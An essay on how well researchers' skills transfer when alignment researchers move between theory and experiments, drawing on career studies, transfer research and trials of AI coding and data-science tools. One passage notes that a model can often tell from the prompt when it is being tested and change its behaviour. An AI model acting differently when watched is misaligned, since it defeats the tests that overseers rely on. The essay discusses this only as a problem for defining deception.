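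In *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran (2015) used a database of nearly every mathematical paper to track which mathematicians changed topic. They labelled the ten most common fields in Soviet mathematics "Soviet-style" and grouped American mathematicians by the field of their first paper. Before the Soviet Union collapsed, those who had started in a Soviet-style field had a 30 to 35% chance of writing each later paper outside those fields. By 2005, the chance had risen to about 50%. Mathematicians who had started in other fields showed no matching shift towards Soviet-style ones. After adjusting for experience and individual differences, Borjas and Doran estimated the relative increase in moves away from Soviet-style work at about 12 percentage points.

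The most prolific mathematicians were the least likely to leave their fields. The arrival of the Soviets had roughly no effect on whether the top 1% or so, who published at least 3.5 papers a year, moved into a new kind of field. Borjas and Doran think they stayed because they gained the most from Soviet ideas. So even an unexpected shock doesn't remove the selection effect, and neither did the closure of MIRI's Agent Foundations team. Comparing the later work of those who left and those who stayed would mean comparing people who differed from the start.

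Changing fields was also slow. Before 1992, mathematicians who had begun in a Soviet-style field took an average of 2.3 years from their previous paper to their first paper outside those fields. They usually took less than a year between two papers in Soviet-style fields. After 1992, the average delay before the first outside paper rose to 5.1 years. Adjusting for the year, the mathematician's experience and their usual pace reduces the increase to about 1.3 years.

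Borjas and Doran admit that they can't tell whether people published less because they changed fields or changed fields because they were already struggling to publish. Those who moved may have needed time to learn new techniques, and may also have found it harder to enter a new area when many others were trying to do the same.

The 2.3-year figure from calmer times is perhaps the most useful for alignment. These people proved theorems before and after they moved, so they only had to learn a new subject, not a new kind of work, which still took more than two years. By that standard, the 20 months between Hilton's last paper with OpenAI colleagues and his first theoretical papers at ARC are unremarkable. Experimental papers on language models come out much faster, so the figure is a poor guide to how long a theorist should need to produce one.

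Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, estimated how much output American mathematicians lost if their earlier work overlapped with that of the Soviets. Someone whose publications had matched the Soviet pattern perfectly would have written about 2.2 fewer papers between 1992 and 2008 than someone whose work was unrelated to it. That is about a third of the 6.8 papers the average American mathematician published in that period. Few people can have lost that much, though, because hardly anyone matched the pattern so closely. Among the ten Americans with the most papers, the highest correlation with the Soviet pattern was 0.63.

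Mathematicians with more overlap also became less likely to write an exceptionally successful paper, and more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution or stop publishing. But these figures include both people who changed topic and people who didn't, so they measure the effect of facing more competitors. The people who moved might have done even worse if they had stayed.

Competition of this kind could mislead someone studying skill transfer in alignment. Interpretability has grown so quickly that a theorist who entered it in 2025 might have found it harder to attract attention than one who entered in 2021, even if their skills transferred equally well.

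### What psychologists find about transfer

Psychologists distinguish near transfer, between closely related skills, from far transfer, between skills with little in common. In *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala (2022) give the example of studying algebra to get better at geometry (near) or Chinese (far). They reviewed research on whether activities such as chess, music, video games and memory exercises improve people's thinking in general.

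The main evidence comes from *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, by Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, which combined 14 earlier meta-analyses covering 21,968 participants. Training appeared to produce a small gain of about 0.12 standard deviations on distantly related tests. But in many of the experiments the comparison group had done nothing, so the trained group might have improved because it expected to. The average gain was 0.00 when the analysis included only experiments that gave the comparison group another activity and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The chess results rest on only three samples of this kind, but the results for other kinds of training were similar. Gains on tests closely related to the training remained under the same analysis.

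This is strong evidence against the hope that years of abstract theoretical research make a person sharper at everything. It is weaker evidence about moves within alignment, because the participants were mostly children and adults who had done a training programme, and the researchers tested them on general abilities and schoolwork. Someone who spends five years learning how AI systems might deceive their developers and then starts designing tests for deception is in a different position. Their knowledge is directly relevant to the new task, and Gobet and Sala would have no reason to expect it to be useless.

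It may therefore be more helpful to ask which skills two jobs share. According to the "identical elements" theory, a skill carries over to a new task to the extent that the task uses it. Schunn and Anderson (1999) set out to test this theory in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*. They add that people may be unable to use even a shared skill without knowledge of the new field. For example, good scientists in every field investigate surprising results, but they have to know what to expect before anything can surprise them. A theorist who joins an experimental team may be willing to investigate anomalies but fail to notice when a training run produces one.

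Schunn and Anderson asked people to work out why spacing out study improves memory. The participants designed experiments on a computer, saw simulated results and then designed more. Four were psychologists who specialised in memory, six were psychologists from other areas, and 30 were undergraduates. The psychologists from other areas used many general experimental design skills that the undergraduates lacked. This is only modest evidence that such skills transfer to distant fields, because the study included few psychologists and all of them already ran psychology experiments.

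Harrison and Schunn (2004), in *The transfer of logically general scientific reasoning skills*, studied fields that were further apart. They gave 11 graduate students in biology and 17 in industrial psychology the same two problems, one from each field. The students had to find out which properties of water encouraged a bacterium that causes sores on fish, and which qualities in a manager affected the objectivity of staff appraisals. The ideal was to change one variable at a time, since someone who changes several can't tell which mattered. The graduate students changed 1.23 variables at a time on average, compared with 1.42 for a group of 33 undergraduates. They also tested a wider range of values and kept better notes on their hypotheses. Harrison and Schunn found no significant difference on any of these measures between the graduate students' work inside and outside their own field, though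 with only 28 graduate students they could easily have missed a modest difference.

These results are encouraging for experimenters who change topic and support Neel Nanda's view that interpretability researchers can take their skills to other empirical safety problems. They are less encouraging for theorists, because everyone who did well had already been trained to run experiments. Also, nothing broke in the simulated laboratory and no result came from a bug, so it left out the hardest part of many real experiments.

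An earlier study by Schraagen, which Schunn and Anderson describe, suggests that this omission matters. Schraagen asked psychologists to design a taste test comparing Coca-Cola with Pepsi and another cola. Those who did not specialise in the senses worked as systematically as those who did, but their designs were much worse. Their plans were logical but unlikely to work in practice. Steinhardt's assessment of Shlegeris is similar.

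The least successful transfer occurred when the kind of work changed as well as the subject. Voss and colleagues asked chemists, political scientists and undergraduates how they would raise crop production in the Soviet Union. The political scientists analysed the problem at length before proposing a few general solutions, even if they knew little about the Soviet Union. The chemists, much like the undergraduates, gave a long list of specific suggestions with little analysis. The chemists may have had the right general skills but lacked the knowledge to apply them. A theorist moving into experimental alignment research is better placed than these chemists, since she at least knows what the problem is and why earlier solutions failed.

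### Distance in topic and distance in method

Alignment researchers who move between theory and experiments often keep their topic and change their method. The studies of scientists' careers use journals, vocabulary, fields or citations to measure how far a scientist has moved, and these all mostly track topic. A measure based on vocabulary would probably rate Hubinger's move from *Risks from Learned Optimization* to *Sleeper Agents* as short, even though his methods changed completely. It would rate Hilton's move from infinite ordinals to estimates about neural networks as very long, although he was proving theorems in both areas.

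Similarly, in the doctoral admissions data, the most common of the shortest moves was from computer hardware to "computer science theory and methods", a distance of only 0.07. That category includes a lot of ordinary computer science, but an engineer who actually went from designing chips to proving theorems would get the same score. The distance from physics to astronomy is more than four times as large, even though they share a lot of mathematics.

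Citations can also exaggerate the distance between fields. Borjas and Doran measured the distance between mathematical fields by how often the fields cited each other, and the median was 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers in most fields cite their own field and a few close neighbours, so almost everything else looks equally remote. An alignment theorist who mainly cites mathematicians might therefore appear as far from people who test language models as from researchers in an unrelated field, despite having read the testers' papers and shared their concerns for years.

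Recording method separately from topic would be better. Researchers could classify each alignment paper by whether it contains proofs, conceptual arguments or experiments on trained models, and then check how people's work fares when they change method but keep their topic. Physics could supply a much larger sample, since physicists have long been divided into theorists and experimenters who work on the same questions. The few who cross over within one speciality would be more comparable to Hubinger or Turner than a mathematician who gave up differential equations.

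## Experiments on using AI tools for unfamiliar technical work

Most of these careers and studies date from before AI could write most of a researcher's code or prove hard theorems. Shlegeris and Kwa already knew how to program when they moved to experimental work, but a theorist making the same move today could ask an AI agent to write the code. Past careers may therefore make changing fields look harder than it now is.

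Researchers have run several experiments on people who use AI for technical work they don't know how to do. The participants were consultants, programmers and students, not alignment researchers, so the results apply only by analogy. Together, the experiments measure how well people do a task with AI and what they can do or explain once they no longer have it.

### Data science by people who aren't data scientists

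*GenAI as an Exoskeleton* (Wiles, Krayer and colleagues) reports a spring 2024 experiment with consultants at the management consulting firm BCG. A random half got ChatGPT with GPT-4 and brief training in using it. The other half got training in using Google and common programming websites. Each consultant had 90 minutes for each of two data-science tasks from a set of three, and 487 finished both. The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT would get them wrong on its own. For comparison, 44 of the firm's data scientists did the same work without AI.

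On the coding task, consultants without ChatGPT scored 63 percentage points below the data scientists' average, and those with it scored 14 points below. The gap was also smaller with ChatGPT on a test of statistical understanding (12 points instead of 32) and on predicting football results (26 instead of 43). With ChatGPT, consultants who already felt comfortable with coding came within 5 points of the data scientists on the coding and statistics tasks.

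Afterwards, everyone answered five technical questions without AI, and the ChatGPT group did no better than the others. This is a crude test of learning, since one question just asked for the probability of three heads in three coin tosses. The ChatGPT group had also become more overconfident about the tool. When shown four problems that GPT-4 couldn't solve, they rated its chance of solving them 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the other group did. That could be harmful, because BCG (2024) had found in earlier work that people given a task beyond the AI's ability tended to rely on it too much and did worse than they would have alone.

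By 2026, an AI agent could produce data science work that looked complete from a written brief, so the human's main job had become deciding whether to trust it. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) observed 20 professionals at a technology company as they spent half an hour using such an agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data didn't record who had left. Without guidance, an agent tends to invent a rule, such as that people with few meetings are about to leave, label the data with it, and train a model to predict those labels from the number of meetings. The model appears about 90% accurate or better because it has learned the rule the agent invented.

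Of the 15 notebooks that contained a trained model, 11 had a circular one. Two of the eight participants with the most data-science expertise noticed that their model was circular, and none of the 12 novices did. The novices' notebooks were somewhat more complete, but the novices could answer only 22% of the questions about what they had built, compared with 51% for the experts. Two designers scored zero on these questions despite handing in complete notebooks, and three of the eight experts also scored zero. One of those experts had given the whole task to several agents and run out of time before checking their work. The study was small, and participants had half an hour for a task that job applicants had been given days to do.

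A theorist might do better than these novices at spotting a circular model, because the flaw resembles the loophole that ARC's researchers closed in their definition of an explanation. But she would have to read the code to find it. Other faults, such as a badly chosen training setting, are harder to recognise by logic alone.

### Learning a skill with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the best-known experiment on learning. The participants were 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, and a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code if asked. All participants then took a quiz without AI.

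Anthropic reported that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, with the largest gap on questions about debugging. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. They weren't much faster partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The engineers without AI made more mistakes with Trio and had to fix them, which may be how they learned to debug Trio code.

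Quiz scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Four engineers who had it write everything averaged 39%, and four who kept asking it to fix their code averaged 24%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, and were faster than everyone except those who had the assistant write everything. Two who had it generate the code and then asked about it averaged 86%, but two people are too few to show much, as a commentary in Engineer's Codex points out. The commentary also notes that the quiz didn't test writing code, the skill AI helps with most, and that 35 minutes with a tutorial is very little time to form a skill.

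Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got the opposite result. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar technical subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later, though the later difference is only marginally significant. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating could account for about a fifth of the first gain. Across 14 other studies, they found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations from learning with AI, which is close to their own estimate for the later test.

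The findings of these two trials can both be right. The students mainly had to absorb facts and arguments, while the engineers had to learn a practical skill, and AI may be better at teaching facts and arguments. If so, it would help an experimenter reading up on how AI systems might deceive people more than a theorist learning to fix a failed training run.

How people use AI also seems to matter in both cases. Students who had AI write their essays got much higher marks, but when they wrote without AI a week later, their essays were no better than those of students who had never had it. Better learners may prefer to ask for explanations, which would be a selection effect. However, Contractor and Reyes also found six experiments that randomly steered people towards using AI as a tutor rather than a substitute, and in four of them this raised later scores.

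In another trial, practice with an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. It is hard to say which group a theorist would resemble, because she is experienced at research but new to experiments. None of these trials followed people for long. The review *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) concludes that recent experiments don't establish a lasting loss of skill.

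### Experienced developers

BCG's data scientists worked without ChatGPT, so the consultants' scores don't show how far behind they would have been if everyone had used it. That missing comparison is the relevant one for an employer choosing between a theorist and an experimenter, because both candidates would have the same AI tools.

In early 2025, AI seemed to do little for people who knew their work well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial that randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks. The 16 developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew more about, and Becker and colleagues said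 that people working on unfamiliar code might well be faster with AI. If that pattern had lasted, AI would have narrowed the gap between newcomers and specialists.

The slowdown in METR's first trial probably didn't last. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, but METR thinks the true savings are larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a saving of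 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

Later estimates are higher but rest on weaker methods. In a May 2026 survey by METR, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, a figure that is hard to take at face value after the first trial. METR's *Notes* summarise a July argument by Thomas Kwa, who left MIRI's theory project for METR. Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI, so he argued that its researchers were plausibly more than twice as productive. If specialists now gain this much, AI could make a theorist far better at experiments without narrowing the gap between her and the specialists.

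### What a theorist still has to learn

A theorist who wants to test one idea mostly needs to get the task done. She can have an AI agent write the experiment and ask an experienced colleague to check it, and it doesn't matter much if she would fail a quiz on the code. A theorist who takes a job as an experimenter has to learn at least enough to recognize when a result is wrong, because colleagues will ask her to check theirs. Debugging matters more for this than it did when Perez wrote his advice, while typing speed and knowledge of library details matter less. Debugging is also where the AI group in Shen and Tamkin's study fell furthest behind.

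AI can also help newcomers find concepts they didn't know to look for. In *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026), researchers who worked across two fields reported that AI helped most in the field they knew less well. Only 27% felt highly confident in that field. One researcher who was new to natural language processing used AI to learn which concepts existed, then searched for them. This approach might have saved Redwood's first team some of the time it lost by not knowing the literature.

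A quick first result is now weaker evidence of skill transfer. When Turner produced a useful steering method within weeks, it was reasonable to infer that he already knew how to work with neural networks. A theorist without that background might now be just as quick with a coding agent.

### Proof systems and the move towards theory

AI can now do much of the technical work that once kept experimenters out of formal theory. In September 2025, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI could help a theorist get unstuck "if you otherwise know what you're doing" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In May 2026, according to Quanta Magazine, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known geometry conjecture from 1946. Aaronson reported in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that by August an OpenAI model had solved ten more significant open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer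 science.

One of the ten concerned games in which two cooperating players may share quantum particles but can't talk to each other. The model proved that if the players can't always win one round, their chance of winning every round when many are played at once falls exponentially with the number of rounds. Yuen (2026) recalls in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he spent a couple of years on this question as a graduate student, and he counts the results among his proudest work. ARC recruits people with this sort of training, so an experimenter with a good proof system can now draw on some of what those recruits learned in their doctorates.

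But the experimenter still has to choose what to prove. Suppose she wants to prove that her model is not deceptive, and defines a deceptive model as one that answers the same prompt differently depending on whether anyone is watching. A model whose answer depends only on the prompt can never be deceptive in this sense. A proof-checking program would accept the one-line proof, but the theorem is useless because a real model can often tell from the prompt whether it is being tested, and behave accordingly.

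An experimenter who had spent years testing models would probably see the problem at once, perhaps sooner than a mathematician who had never tested one. Proof systems might therefore make experimental knowledge more useful in theoretical work, because they could supply the mathematics that experimenters lack while the experimenters judge whether a definition fits real models. This is speculative, and many definitions go wrong in ways that only a mathematician would notice. In agent foundations, people would still have to find the right definitions even if a machine could prove the theorems, and finding them may be the hardest part.

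Checking is also slow because, although a proof-checking program can confirm that a proof is valid, people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) warns of "odorless" proofs, which pass every formal test but give little insight. The lack of insight would be tolerable in a proof that one of ARC's algorithms works, since the guarantee is useful by itself, but it would be a serious drawback in research like MIRI's, whose purpose was to make people less confused.

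Even specialists find it laborious to check an AI's proofs. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher describes having an AI solve one of their own problems, then spending so long working through the answer that other work fell behind. The researcher wasn't sure the proof had given them much intuition. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), which presents AI-guided proofs in one branch of analysis, predicts that the method will spread to fields with enough human experts to verify and repair the arguments. An experimenter without mathematical training couldn't verify and repair them alone.

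The mathematician Aaron Pixton's experience suggests that theorists may get more help with code than experimenters get with theory. Pixton (2026) describes routine computations to a coding agent in ordinary language and finds that it handles them well. He says AI's contribution to his understanding of mathematics became positive only this year and is still relatively small. But he could already write such code and can check the results against his mathematics, so he is better placed to use these tools than most people who change field.

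Duleba began retraining as a theorist when capable AI tools were already common, but she still depended on Wentworth's explanations because parts of his theory are unwritten and so unavailable to any AI. ARC's contest is a more promising place for an experimenter to start, because ARC has already chosen the problem. For the same reason, winning it with an AI's help would not show that the winner could have come up with the problem.
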